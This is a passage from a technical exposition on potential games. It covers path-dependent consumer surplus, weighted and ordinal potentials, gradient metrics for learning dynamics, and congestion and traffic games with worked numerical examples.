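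Economists encountered route-dependent totals long before game theory. In 1844 the French engineer Jules Dupuit proposed measuring the benefit of a good by consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would pay and what they do pay. When one price rises, the lost surplus is an area beside the demand curve. Three years later another engineer, Louis Bordas, considered a tax on quarry rock, for which brick is a substitute. *Consumer surplus* (Ekelund and Hébert, 1985) quotes him asking whether brick should stay at its original price while the tax rises, and noting that "the result will be quite different according to what is done".

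Suppose that with taxes of t1 on rock and t2 on brick, buyers want 10 − t1 + t2/2 units of rock and 10 − t2 + t1/4 units of brick. The government introduces a tax of 1 on each. If it taxes rock first, buyers lose 9.5 on rock and then 9.75 on brick, 19.25 in all. If it taxes brick first, they lose 9.5 on brick and then 10 on rock, or 19.5. The gap of 0.25 is the difference between the two cross-price effects, 1/2 and 1/4. This is the calculation that gave the loop sum in case B, with demands in place of incentives and prices in place of strategies. Ševček (2022), in *The Consumer Surplus Line Integral Revisited*, finds early versions of this integral in Harold Hotelling's 1938 work.

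A single buyer's cross-price effects can differ because a higher price makes the buyer poorer, and a buyer who becomes poorer cuts back more on some goods than on others. The order of the price changes doesn't matter if a 1 percent rise in income would increase by the same percentage the buyer's purchases of each good whose price changes. Ševček describes the assumptions behind path independence as quite restrictive.

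John Hicks's measures do not depend on the path. One of them is the amount of money the buyer would need, after the price changes, to be as well off as before. The least spending that achieves a given level of well-being is a single function of the prices, so this amount depends only on the initial and final prices. The function acts as a potential for the demands of a buyer whose losses are always compensated. *Empirical welfare analysis for discrete choice* (2018) likewise finds that when people choose among several alternatives and more than one price changes, ordinary surplus becomes path-dependent while Hicks's measures remain well defined. Robert Willig took another approach, keeping ordinary surplus and fixing a rule for choosing the path. Dixit and Weller (1977), in *The Three Consumer's Surpluses*, call this idea "ingenious". The rule gives a unique number by convention, and that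 number is useful to the extent that it approximates one of Hicks's.

### Local and global potentials

Symmetric cross-effects guarantee a potential only if the space of profiles has no holes. The smooth test in the previous section required each strategy to lie in an interval, which rules out holes.

An agent on a circular road of length L receives 1 for each unit it moves clockwise and loses 1 for each unit it moves back. On any stretch shorter than the full road, the clockwise distance from the start of the stretch is a potential, because it rises by exactly what the agent receives. The local test holds everywhere, since there is no second agent whose cross-effects could differ. But a full clockwise lap earns the agent L and brings it back to its starting point, where a potential must return to its original value, so no single function can be a potential for the whole road. Clockwise distance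 from a fixed point fails because it drops by L when the agent passes that point, while the agent goes on earning.

*Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (Zhang, Imani and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that learn together, gives the general condition: symmetric cross-effects imply a potential on an open region that is simply connected, meaning that every loop can shrink to a point without leaving the region. A lap of the ring cannot shrink this way. The proof for rectangles added up the differences between cross-effects over the area inside a loop, which does not work for a loop around a hole because part of that area is missing.

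A payoff that depends only on position cannot reward a lap around the ring. If standing at point s is worth v(s), moving from a to b gains v(b) − v(a), so a full lap gains v(a) − v(a) = 0. A payoff for movement can reward a lap, because two agents at the same point may have collected different amounts on the way there. Counting completed laps turns the ring into an endless line, on which total clockwise distance is a potential, but the count is then a memory stored in the agent's environment.

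Reinforcement learning systems learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, and their designers often add bonuses for moving from one state to another. A standard precaution, called potential shaping, is to set the bonus for each step to the value of a single function at the new state minus its value at the old state, adjusted for discounting. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that the total bonus then depends only on where a path starts and ends and how many steps it takes. It also shows that bonuses that pass a local test need not have this form unless the permitted moves meet further conditions.

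When several agents each choose a point on their own ring, payoffs still depend only on the profile, so an agent that goes once around its ring while the others stay put has no net gain. If cross-effects are also symmetric and every combination of strategies is allowed, the game has an exact potential even though the strategy space has holes. This is because any round trip can be deformed, without changing its loop sum, into laps made by one agent at a time, and each of those laps sums to zero.

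Forbidding a combination of strategies can break this guarantee. Let two agents each choose 1, 2 or 3, with payoffs u1 = x1·(x2 − 2) and u2 = x2·(2 − x1), and forbid the profile (2, 2). Hino's test checks only the loops between neighbouring strategies. All four of those loops pass through (2, 2), so none is left to check. Yet going clockwise from (1, 3) round the eight remaining profiles, the agent who moves gains 1 at every step, for a total of 8. The four-move loop between the corners also totals 8, with a gain of 2 per move, so the full loop test still shows that the game has no exact potential.

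## Weighted and ordinal potentials, and Lyapunov functions

When one agent in the prisoner's dilemma counted its payoffs in half-dollars, the game lost its exact potential, although both agents still had the same reasons to defect. Game theorists use several weaker kinds of potential for such games. *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games* (Ewerhart, 2017) defines weighted, ordinal and generalised ordinal potentials. *Best-response potential games* (Voorneveld, 2000) introduced a kind that follows only the agents' best replies, and *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games* (Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk) uses a weaker version of it, the pseudo-potential.

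| Kind | Condition on P | What P preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | P changes by the mover's gain | The size of every gain |
| Weighted | P changes by the mover's gain times a fixed positive number for that agent | The size of every gain, in each agent's own units |
| Ordinal | P rises if and only if the mover gains | The direction of every move, and all pure equilibria |
| Generalised ordinal | P rises whenever the mover gains, and may do anything when the mover is indifferent | The end of every improving path in a finite game |
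| Best-response | Against any choices by the others, the same strategies maximise P and the agent's payoff | Best replies, and all pure equilibria |
| Pseudo | Against any choices by the others, a strategy that maximises P is a best reply | At least one pure equilibrium, if P has a maximum |

Every exact potential is a weighted potential, every weighted potential is an ordinal potential, and every ordinal potential is both a generalised ordinal potential and a best-response potential. Neither of these last two kinds implies the other, but both are pseudo-potentials.

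### Different units

In the half-dollar game, agent 2's weight is 1/2. Halving its gains restores the original payoffs, so the original P is a weighted potential.

Linear incentives have a weighted potential if multiplying each agent i's payoff by some positive weight ci makes the cross-effects symmetric. With two agents this means c1·m12 = c2·m21, which positive weights can satisfy only if m12 and m21 have the same sign or are both zero. If m12 = 1 and m21 = 1/4, for example, weights of 1 and 4 work. In case B the signs differ, so no positive weights work.

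With three agents, the weights must satisfy three equations at once:

c1·m12 = c2·m21, c2·m23 = c3·m32, c3·m31 = c1·m13.

Multiplying the left sides together and the right sides together puts c1·c2·c3 on both sides, and cancelling it leaves

m12·m23·m31 = m13·m32·m21.

If no coefficient is zero, this condition and matching signs within each pair are also sufficient. The values c1 = 1, c2 = m12/m21 and c3 = c2·m23/m32 are then positive and satisfy all three equations.

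The three colleagues who chose keyboards fail this test. Each cares twice as much about matching one colleague as about matching the other, so the products are 2·2·2 = 8 in one direction and 1 in the other. Yet any two of them, with the third's choice fixed, have a weighted potential. The weights that work for colleagues 1 and 2, and for 2 and 3, do not work for 3 and 1. By contrast, a game has an exact potential whenever all its two-agent games do.

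For smooth nonlinear payoffs, one set of weights must make the cross-effects symmetric at every profile, which is still a strong requirement.

### Gains that agree only in direction

The contest in which two rivals' chances of winning equal their shares of the spending has no weighted potential either, because the cross-effects have opposite signs wherever the rivals spend different amounts. If agent i's only cost is its spending xi, its payoff for a prize of value v is xi·(v/(x1 + x2) − 1). Now let

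P = x1·x2·(v/(x1 + x2) − 1).

P is agent 1's payoff multiplied by x2, and also agent 2's payoff multiplied by x1. When agent 1 moves, x2 stays the same, so P rises exactly when agent 1's payoff does. The same holds for agent 2, so P is an ordinal potential as long as both agents spend something. In effect, each agent has a weight that depends on what the other spends.

The same construction works whenever each agent's payoff is its own strategy times a factor common to all agents. Cournot firms with the same constant unit cost are an example, because each firm's profit is its output times the same margin. Their game has an ordinal potential even when demand is curved and no exact potential exists.

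Nocke and Schutz (2025), in *Oligopoly, Complementarities, and Transformed Potentials*, extend this to firms that each set prices for several products. They assume that the ratio of demand for two products does not depend on the price of a third. Each firm's profit is then a common factor, which depends on all prices, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the firm's own prices. Multiplying the common factor by all the firms' own factors gives an ordinal potential. Nocke and Schutz prove that it has a maximum, so an equilibrium exists, even if some products are complements or a regulator caps prices.

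Nocke and Schutz note that nobody has a complete test for ordinal potentials like the cross-derivative test for exact ones. They instead apply one increasing function to all payoffs and then run the cross-derivative test. Where payoffs in the contest are positive, the logarithm works because the log of agent i's payoff is ln xi, which depends only on its own spending, plus a term common to both agents. Nocke and Schutz also looked for demand systems that pass the test no matter which firm owns which product, and found that only linear and logarithmic transformations of payoffs can make a system pass.

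An ordinal potential can misrepresent choices under uncertainty. In the two drivers' game, let P be 5 if both drive on the left, 1 if both drive on the right and 0 otherwise. P rises exactly when a mover gains, so it is an ordinal potential. It is an equilibrium of the game for both drivers to choose sides by tossing fair coins, but if they received P as their payoff, each would do better driving on the left when the other tosses a coin. A weighted potential avoids this, because multiplying an agent's payoffs by a fixed positive number does not change which of two averages is larger.

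### Sorting the graph of improving moves

Suppose matching pennies is changed so that agent 2 gets 0 whenever agent 1 shows heads. Starting with agent 1 on heads and agent 2 on tails, agent 1 gains by switching to tails, then agent 2 by switching to heads, then agent 1 by switching back to heads. In the original game agent 2 would now gain by switching back to tails, but here it is indifferent, so both showing heads is an equilibrium. Assigning 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four profiles in this order gives a generalised ordinal potential. The game has no ordinal potential, because P would have to rise with each of the three switches and yet be equal at the first and last profiles, between which agent 2 is indifferent.

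Milchtaich, in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, represents a finite game as a graph, with an arrow from one profile to another whenever a single agent gains by making that move. A generalised ordinal potential P must increase along every arrow, so none exists if the arrows form a cycle. If they form no cycle, let P(s) be minus the number of moves in the longest improving path from s. When an agent gains by moving from s to t, adding that move to the start of any improving path from t gives a path from s that is one move longer, so P(t) is at least P(s) + 1. A finite game therefore has a generalised ordinal potential exactly when its improving moves cannot cycle.

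Sorting the graph finds this P without listing any paths. The profiles with no outgoing arrows, which are the pure equilibria, get the value 0 and are deleted along with the arrows that lead to them. The profiles that now have no outgoing arrows get −1 and are deleted in the same way, the next get −2, and so on. If profiles remain but each still has an outgoing arrow, they contain a cycle and the game has no generalised ordinal potential. In ordinary matching pennies this happens at the first step, because all four profiles have an outgoing arrow.

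Ordinal potentials need a stricter test. Mark Voorneveld and Henk Norde proved in 1997 that a finite game has one exactly when no closed path of unilateral deviations contains a gain but no loss. Lakheshar and Rezagholi (2026), in *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning*, turn this into a procedure. They draw an arrow for every unilateral move that does not make the mover worse off, and group profiles that can reach each other along the arrows. The game has an ordinal potential if and only if no move within a group makes its mover better off, and sorting the groups then gives P. The computation grows in proportion to the numbers of profiles and arrows, which is still a lot for many agents, since twenty agents with two strategies each have 1,048,576 profiles. In games with infinitely many strategies, ruling out such closed paths is not enough, and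 Voorneveld and Norde add a condition on how the profiles can be ordered.

Agents can often reach an equilibrium even if their improving moves can cycle. The three colleagues can keep switching keyboards in a cycle, but whenever they disagree, the odd one out gains 3 by joining the other two. Milchtaich calls a function a weak potential if, at every profile that is not an equilibrium, at least one improving move raises it. If improving moves can lead to an equilibrium from every profile, one such function is minus the smallest number of improving moves needed to reach one. For the colleagues, it is 0 when all three use the same keyboard and −1 otherwise. Nikolai Kukushkin proved that every finite game in which agents move in turn and see all earlier moves has a weak potential, although improving moves can cycle in many such games.

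### Best replies only

Suppose that in matching pennies each agent can also keep its coin in its pocket. Keeping the coin pays 2 whatever the other agent does, and showing a coin when the other agent keeps its own pays 0. Keeping the coin is always the unique best reply, so the number of coins in pockets is a best-response potential. The game has no generalised ordinal potential, because agents can still improve their payoffs in a cycle by switching between heads and tails. Agents who move to their best replies reach equilibrium after one move each, while agents who accept any improvement may cycle forever.

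In the contest over a prize worth v to each rival, agent 1's marginal payoff is positive exactly when v·x2 is greater than (x1 + x2)². The function v·x1·x2 − (x1 + x2)³/3 has slope v·x2 − (x1 + x2)² in x1, so it peaks at the same x1 as agent 1's payoff. The same holds for agent 2, so the function is a best-response potential as long as both spend something. Ewerhart (2017), in *The lottery contest is a best-response potential game*, established such a potential for any number of rivals. Adding x2 to agent 1's payoff and x1 to agent 2's changes neither agent's incentives, but the payoffs then always sum to v, so whatever one rival gains the other loses. Ewerhart concluded that this game of pure conflict has the same best replies as a game where both agents receive identical payoffs.

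The changed version of matching pennies has a pseudo-potential but no best-response potential, so a pseudo-potential is weaker still. When agent 1 shows heads, both of agent 2's choices are best replies, so a best-response potential would have to be equal at the two profiles. But the three improving moves force it to be higher at one of them. The P from the sorted graph is a pseudo-potential because the choice with the higher P only has to be one of agent 2's best replies.

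Dubey and his co-authors found pseudo-potentials in games where others affect an agent only through an aggregate, such as total output, and where agents' best replies either all rise or all fall as others do more. These games have pure equilibria even if strategies come in indivisible units, as when Cournot firms can produce only whole ships. Kukushkin's *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* (2005) proved that, in a related class of games, improving paths made of best replies lead to equilibria.

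### A test at the equilibrium

Ewerhart shows that if a smooth game has a generalised ordinal potential, then at an equilibrium the slopes of any two agents' best replies to each other cannot have opposite signs.

To see why, suppose that agent 1's best reply rises with x2, that agent 2's falls as x1 rises, and that the two move clockwise around the corners of a tiny square centred on the equilibrium. Along the top side, x2 is above its equilibrium value, so agent 1's best reply lies to the right of centre. Close to the equilibrium, agent 1's payoff is almost a symmetric parabola with its peak at the best reply, so agent 1 gains by moving from the left corner to the right one. The other three moves are gains for similar reasons. The moves therefore form an improvement cycle, which rules out a generalised ordinal potential. In case B, the agents followed this cycle in the table of moves.

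If two rivals in a contest value the prize at V1 and V2, the slopes of their best replies at the equilibrium are (V1 − V2)/(2V2) for agent 1 and (V2 − V1)/(2V1) for agent 2. These have opposite signs unless V1 = V2. The contest has an ordinal potential when the valuations are equal, but any difference between them rules out even a generalised ordinal potential. If one valuation is more than about 5.8 times the other, the product of the slopes is below −1, and rivals who take turns playing best replies move away from the equilibrium. Ewerhart's other examples of games without such a potential include a market where one firm sets a price and its competitor sets a quantity.

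With three or more agents and no zero cross-effects, a game can have a generalised ordinal potential only if some positive weights make the cross-effects symmetric at the equilibrium. The weights may differ between equilibria, and there may be no such weights at other profiles. This is why the contest with equal valuations can have an ordinal potential even though its cross-effects have opposite signs almost everywhere. When incentives are linear, however, the cross-effects are the same at every profile, so weights that work at the equilibrium work everywhere. A game with linear incentives, nonzero cross-effects and an equilibrium therefore has a generalised ordinal potential only if it has a weighted potential.

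Ewerhart's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they can be inconclusive when a cross-effect is zero. In one of his examples, the payoffs are −(x1 + x2)² and −(x1 + x2)⁶. Both agents want the sum to be as close to zero as possible, so −(x1 + x2)² is an ordinal potential. But at an equilibrium the cross-effects are −2 and 0, which no positive weights can make equal.

### Gradients under another measure of distance

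The gradient of a function points in the direction of steepest increase, which depends on how one measures distance. A metric assigns to each point a symmetric matrix G, and the squared length of a small step v from that point is vᵀGv, which must be positive for every nonzero step. The gradient of a function L under this metric is the inverse of G times the list of L's slopes. If L is a weighted potential, its slope in xi is ci times agent i's incentive, so the incentive field is the gradient of L when G is the diagonal matrix with entries c1, c2 and so on. Another metric does the same for the replicator dynamic, a model of how strategies spread through a population.

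Agents who adjust continuously in the direction of their incentives g may therefore be climbing a common function under some metric, even if the game has no potential. Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012), in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, proved that if a process has a strict Lyapunov function L, then away from its resting points it is the gradient of L under some metric. For a process that climbs L, a strict Lyapunov function is one that rises at a positive rate everywhere except at resting points, where the process stops.

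The proof builds the metric directly. At any point that is not a resting point, each possible step splits into a part along g and a part that keeps L constant. The metric makes these two parts perpendicular and sets the squared length of g equal to the rate at which L rises along g. The directions that keep L constant can have any lengths. The inner product of g with any step then equals the rate at which L changes along that step, so g is the gradient of L.

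In case B with a1 = a2 = 1, the function L = −((x1 − 1)² + x2²)/2 measures closeness to the equilibrium (1, 0) and is a strict Lyapunov function. At (1, 1) the incentives are (1, −1) and the slopes of L are (0, −1). Using ordinary lengths along the level curves of L, the construction gives the metric with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), whose inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying the inverse by (0, −1) gives (1, −1), which matches the incentives. So although case B has no potential of any kind in the table, its incentives are the gradient of L under the constructed metric away from the equilibrium.

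At (2, 0), however, the same construction gives a metric with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The metric depends on the direction from the equilibrium but not the distance, so points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium can have quite different metrics. No continuous metric can include the equilibrium. Bílý (2014), in *Transformations of ODEs into gradient systems in stationary points*, studied when a metric does extend to an equilibrium.

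The eigenvalues of the process at a resting point often settle whether it is a gradient there. Near that point, a smooth process is nearly linear. Real eigenvalues of its matrix correspond to motion in a straight line toward or away from the point, and complex ones to rotation. If the process is a gradient, the matrix is the inverse of G times the symmetric matrix of L's second derivatives. This product always has real eigenvalues, because G is symmetric and gives every step a positive length. Bárta, in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, concludes that one complex eigenvalue at a resting point with an invertible matrix excludes a gradient metric around it, for any twice-differentiable Lyapunov function. Case B has the eigenvalues −1 + i and −1 − i, whose real part makes the agents converge and whose imaginary part makes them spiral.

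*Characterisation of gradient flows on finite state Markov chains* (2014) shows when a linear process is a gradient flow. For a system that jumps at random between finitely many states, the evolution of the probabilities is a gradient flow for some metric exactly when its matrix has real eigenvalues and is diagonalisable, meaning that its eigenvectors span the whole space. The same algebra applies to linear incentives. With two agents the eigenvalues are −1 ± √(m12·m21), and the test agrees with the one for a weighted potential, even when exactly one cross-effect is zero, where the eigenvalues are real but the matrix is not diagonalisable.

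With three agents the two tests can disagree. Let m12 = 1/2 and m21 = −1/2, so that agent 1 pursues agent 2 while agent 2 moves away. Let m13 = m31 = 1 and m23 = m32 = 0. The eigenvalues are −1, about −0.13 and about −1.87. Because they are all real and different, continuous adjustment by all three agents is the gradient of a single function under a constant metric, even at the equilibrium. But agents 1 and 2 have an improvement cycle, so the game has no generalised ordinal potential. The function rises when all three agents adjust together at the same speed, but an agent who moves alone can raise its own payoff and lower the function.

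## Congestion, traffic and large populations

When the travel time on a road depends only on the number of cars, two drivers who share the road delay each other by the same amount. Sharing a resource in this way produces the symmetric cross-effects that an exact potential requires, whatever the drivers' origins, destinations or other choices.

### Rosenthal's potential

In a congestion game, each agent chooses a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route. When n agents use resource r, each incurs a cost c_r(n), and an agent's total cost is the sum over the resources it uses. Agents want low costs, so it is convenient to look for a function Φ that falls by the same amount as an agent's cost when that agent alone changes its choice. The potential P is then −Φ.

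To find Φ, empty the roads and let the drivers set out one at a time, adding up the cost that each one meets on joining. The first driver on road r meets cr(1), the second meets cr(2), and so on, whoever they are. If nr drivers end up on road r, the total is

Φ = Σr [cr(1) + cr(2) + … + cr(nr)].

Suppose a driver now switches from road r to road s. The sum for r loses its last term, cr(nr), which was the driver's cost on r. The sum for s gains the term cs(ns + 1), which is the driver's cost on s. Φ therefore changes by exactly the change in the driver's cost. The argument does not require costs to rise with use, so it also covers resources whose costs fall as more people share them.

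For example, three drivers each choose between road A and road B. When n drivers use a road, the trip takes each of them 10n minutes on road A and 16 + 4n minutes on road B.

| Drivers on A | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Φ | Total minutes for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 28 | 72 | 84 |
| 1 | 10 | 24 | 54 | 58 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 30 | – | 60 | 90 |

If all three drivers start on B, the first to switch saves 18 minutes and Φ falls from 72 to 54. The next saves 4 minutes and Φ falls to 50. The last driver on B would lose 10 minutes by switching, so the drivers stop with two on A and one on B, where Φ is lowest. Total time is lowest with only one driver on A, and a toll on A could bring about that split.

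### Every finite potential game is a congestion game

Conversely, Monderer and Shapley proved that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to some congestion game. A short proof splits each agent i's payoff into a common term V and a term Wi that agent i cannot affect. The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the proof, with V equal to 0, 2 or 3 when none, one or both of the agents defect.

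Suppose resources give their users payoffs instead of charging them, and there is one resource for each of the four outcomes. An agent who cooperates uses the two resources for the outcomes in which it cooperates, and an agent who defects uses the other two. Exactly one resource then has two users, the one for the outcome that occurs. If each resource gives its outcome's V to each user when it has two users, and nothing otherwise, both agents receive V.

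The construction adds two more resources for agent 1, labelled "2 cooperates" and "2 defects". Agent 1 always uses both, and agent 2 uses the one whose label is false, which leaves agent 1 alone on the one whose label is true. Each of these resources gives its W to a lone user and nothing to two users, so agent 1 receives 3 if agent 2 cooperates and −2 if it defects. Two similar resources for agent 2 complete the game, which has eight resources and the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma.

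No road behaves like these resources, which give a payoff only when one exact number of agents uses them. The theorem means that congestion games and exact potential games have the same mathematical structure, but it does not make the prisoner's dilemma a model of traffic. Sandholm notes that the equivalence fails for infinite populations.

### Users of different size

Suppose that a car has size 1 and a truck size 2, that the delay d(x) on a road depends on the total size x of the vehicles on it, and that a vehicle's cost is its size times the delay. We can again add up the costs as vehicles join, but now the total may depend on the order. If the car joins first, the total is 1·d(1) + 2·d(3). If the truck joins first, it is 2·d(2) + 1·d(3). With d(x) = x, both orders give 7. With d(x) = x², they give 19 and 17, so the loop sum is not zero and no exact potential exists.

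Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2011), in *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games*, showed that affine delays, of the form αx + β, are the only ones that guarantee an exact potential for every congestion game with users of different sizes. An exercise sheet from Goethe University Frankfurt gives this potential as Rosenthal's sum, with the users added in any fixed order and each term multiplied by the user's size.

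A weighted potential also allows exponential delays. It requires the ratio of the truck's effect on the car to the car's effect on the truck to stay the same whatever other traffic is on the road. With d(x) = x², the truck delays the car by 9 − 1 = 8, and the car delays the truck by 9 − 4 = 5. If another car is already on the road, these delays become 12 and 7, so no fixed weights work. With d(x) = 2^x, the delays are 6 and 4, and another car doubles both. Harks and colleagues found that a weighted potential is guaranteed only for affine delays and for exponential delays of the form a·e^(φx) + b, where a and b may differ between roads but φ must be the same on all of them.

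The same two families reappear in the question of equilibrium. According to *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, if delays are continuous and there may be three or more users, affine and exponential delays are also the only ones that guarantee a pure equilibrium. A particular game with other delays may still have one, but here is one that does not. A car can take road a, or roads b and c. A truck can take road b, or roads a and c. Road a always takes 10 minutes. The others slow down with the total size of the vehicles on them:

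| Total size on the road | Road b | Road c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 |

The car starts on a and the truck on b. The truck switches to a and c, cutting its time from 13 to 12. The car then switches to b and c, cutting its time from 10 to 9. The truck, now delayed on c, returns to b, cutting its time from 18 to 14. The car then returns to a, cutting its time from 15 to 10. These are the only four profiles, and in each of them one vehicle can cut its time by switching.

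This example depends on routes that overlap. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, showed that if each user picks a single resource and all users of a resource have the same delay, improving moves always end, however different the users' sizes. When delays strictly increase with load, this follows from listing the resources' delays from longest to shortest. A user who gains by moving leaves a resource with delay D for one whose new delay is below D, and the delay on the old resource also drops below D. Each move therefore lowers the list in dictionary order, so the list can never repeat. Such games have a generalised ordinal potential even when the delays rule out a weighted one.

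For the general case, researchers have turned to approximate potentials, including the one in *A Unifying Approximate Potential for Weighted Congestion Games* (2020). At a profile that minimises such a function, users may still gain by moving, but only up to a known bound.

### Users with their own costs

Crowding may also affect some agents more than others. In Milchtaich's model, each agent picks one resource and has its own payoff functions, which never rise with the number of others using that resource. All agents add equally to the crowd, but their effects on each other need not be symmetric, because sharing a resource may barely lower agent 1's payoff while greatly lowering agent 2's.

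One of Milchtaich's examples has two agents choosing among three resources, such as cafés. Agent 1 most prefers being alone in café 1, followed by café 2 (shared or not), café 3, and sharing café 1. Agent 2 most prefers being alone in café 2, followed by café 1 (shared or not), café 3, and sharing café 2. Suppose agent 1 starts in café 3 and agent 2 in café 2. Agent 1 moves to café 2, agent 2 moves to café 3, agent 1 moves to café 1, agent 2 joins it there, agent 1 moves to café 3, and agent 2 returns to café 2. Each move is an improvement for the agent who makes it, yet both agents end where they started, so the game does not have even a generalised ordinal potential.

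The café game does have two pure equilibria, one with each agent alone in its favourite café and one with the two swapped. Milchtaich proved that every game of this kind has at least one. The proof adds agents one at a time, and each newcomer chooses the resource that is best for it. This can make only agents already there want to leave. If one does, it moves to its own best resource, where another agent may then want to leave. At each stage, the resource that has just received an agent holds one more than before the newcomer came, and every other resource holds the same number as before. A mover's choice therefore stays best for it, so each agent moves at most once and the moves end in an equilibrium that includes the newcomer.

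Milchtaich also showed that some sequence of best replies leads to equilibrium from any profile, so if agents take turns in random order and move to best replies, they reach an equilibrium with probability one. With only two resources, every sequence of improving moves ends. Milchtaich cites an experiment in which six sticklebacks, fed from both ends of a tank, divided themselves on average in proportion to the food supply, so that no fish could eat faster by changing ends. But when agents differ in both payoff functions and size, a pure equilibrium may not exist, as in his example with three resources and three agents of sizes 1, 2 and 3.

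### Large populations and the three-way test

For large populations, Sandholm's condition for a potential is called externality symmetry, which means that adding people who use strategy i must affect the payoff of strategy j as much as adding people who use j affects the payoff of i. Road networks meet this condition because extra drivers on one route slow another only on the streets the two routes share, and these streets are the same whichever route gets the extra drivers.

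Externality symmetry is too strict a condition if the size of the population is fixed. Suppose that people meet in random pairs. Someone who plays strategy 1 gets 4 against strategy 1 and 0 against strategy 2. Someone who plays strategy 2 gets 3 against strategy 1 and 2 against strategy 2. An additional person playing 2 adds 0 to the payoff of strategy 1, while an additional person playing 1 adds 3 to the payoff of strategy 2, so externality symmetry seems to fail. A potential still exists because people choose by comparing payoffs and can join one strategy only by leaving the other. With shares x1 and x2, strategy 1's advantage is 4x1 − (3x1 + 2x2) = x1 − 2x2. The function f = x1²/2 + x2² changes at exactly this rate when people move from strategy 2 to strategy 1, so it is a potential.

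Sandholm therefore redefined potentials for populations of fixed size, requiring only that f match differences between payoffs. Any game with a single population and two strategies then has a potential, because the population can move only along a line and every continuous function of one variable has an antiderivative.

With three strategies, the population can move in two independent directions, and there is something to check. Let aij be the payoff of strategy i when it meets strategy j. If people switch from strategy 3 to strategy 2, the advantage of strategy 1 over strategy 3 changes at the rate (a12 − a13) − (a32 − a33). If people switch from 3 to 1, the advantage of strategy 2 over strategy 3 changes at the rate (a21 − a23) − (a31 − a33). A potential exists if and only if these rates are equal. The term a33 cancels, leaving

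a12 + a23 + a31 = a13 + a32 + a21.

Number rock, paper and scissors 1, 2 and 3, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss −1. The left side adds the payoffs of rock against paper, paper against scissors and scissors against rock, which all lose, for a total of −3. The right side adds the payoffs of the three winning matches, for a total of 3. The two sides differ, so rock-paper-scissors has no potential, which fits the cycles that experimenters have observed in play. More generally, if a win is worth w and a loss −l, the totals are −3l and 3w, which are equal only if winning and losing are worth the same.

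With more than three strategies, each set of three must pass the test. *Games, graphs and Kirchhoff laws* (Szabó, Borsos and Szombati, 2019) notes that checking the sets that include strategy 1 is enough, which gives (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 equations for n strategies, or 36 for ten. The paper derives the test from the four-step loops of the two-agent game. With three strategies each, that game has four independent loops. In a symmetric game, where the two agents have the same options and payoffs, the payoff changes around two of these loops always sum to zero, and the other two loops give the same equation, the three-way condition. The paper also shows that any symmetric two-agent game is the sum of a game with a potential and a combination of rock-paper-scissors games, each among three strategies, with all other strategies having zero payoff.

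If people can stay out, the level of payoffs matters again. Suppose, following an example of Sandholm's, that each of several bus lines becomes less attractive as it carries more passengers and as the total number of travellers grows. If the total is fixed, a potential exists even if the total affects some lines more than others. If people may also stay at home, an extra passenger on line 1 raises the total and may reduce line 2's payoff more than an extra passenger on line 2 reduces line 1's. A potential then exists only if the total affects all the lines equally.

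### Differences that a large population smooths out

Mixing cars and trucks is less of an obstacle to a potential function when each vehicle is a tiny part of the traffic. A vehicle of small size w then adds about w times the slope of the delay function to everyone's delay, whatever the function's shape, so multiplying each vehicle's cost by its size makes all cross-effects symmetric. When each truck is a significant part of the traffic, this works only for affine delays, because the slope of a curved delay function changes over the load that one truck adds.

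*Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (Dupont, Petit and Séguret, 2026) replaces the loops of four deviations with triangles. It shows that a potential exists if and only if the cost changes sum to zero around every triangle of straight paths between population states. This condition fails when people contribute unequally to congestion. Rescaling costs restores a potential if congestion depends on a single weighted total, such as the combined size of the vehicles, but generally not if it depends on two or more different totals.

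Dupont and colleagues apply their analysis to drivers of electric cars, who choose a charging station and need different amounts of energy. Suppose that the wait at one station depends on the number of cars, that the wait at another depends on the total energy they need, and that a third never has a queue. At the first station all drivers delay each other equally, so their costs need equal weights to follow a single potential function. At the second a driver who needs twice the energy causes twice the delay, so that driver's costs need twice the weight. No single set of weights works for both stations. Dupont and colleagues nevertheless prove that a pure equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions. They add random shocks to the drivers' costs, find an equilibrium of the noisy game and let the noise shrink to zero. If costs never fall as any of the totals rises, the equilibrium is also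 unique.

### Roads that slow each other down

Beckmann's traffic function is Rosenthal's sum with a continuous flow in place of individual drivers. Dafermos extended it to roads whose flows affect each other equally, but flows at real junctions often affect each other unequally.

Suppose ten drivers choose between a main road and a bypass that always takes 6 minutes, while ten others choose between a side road and a bypass that always takes 10 minutes. The side road joins the main road and must give way. The main road takes x1 minutes when x1 drivers use it, and the side road takes x2 + x1 minutes when x2 drivers use it. One more car on the main road delays everybody on the side road by a minute, but one more car on the side road doesn't delay anybody on the main road. Because these two effects differ, no function can have these travel times as its slopes. Rescaling the travel times can't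 make the effects equal, since one of them is zero.

The equilibrium is still easy to find. Six drivers use the main road, which then takes 6 minutes, the same as its bypass. Four use the side road, which takes 4 + 6 = 10 minutes, also the same as its bypass.

In 1980 Dafermos gave a way to handle such networks in general, building on a condition that Michael Smith had published the year before. Let f* be the flows on the roads and t(f*) the travel times that these flows produce. The flows are an equilibrium if and only if

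Σr tr(f*)·(fr − f*r) ≥ 0

for all other flows f that get everybody to their destination. Hold the travel times fixed at their present values, and the inequality means that no rerouting would reduce the drivers' total time. It fails as soon as somebody has a faster route, because moving that driver alone would reduce the total. Mathematicians call a condition of this form a variational inequality.

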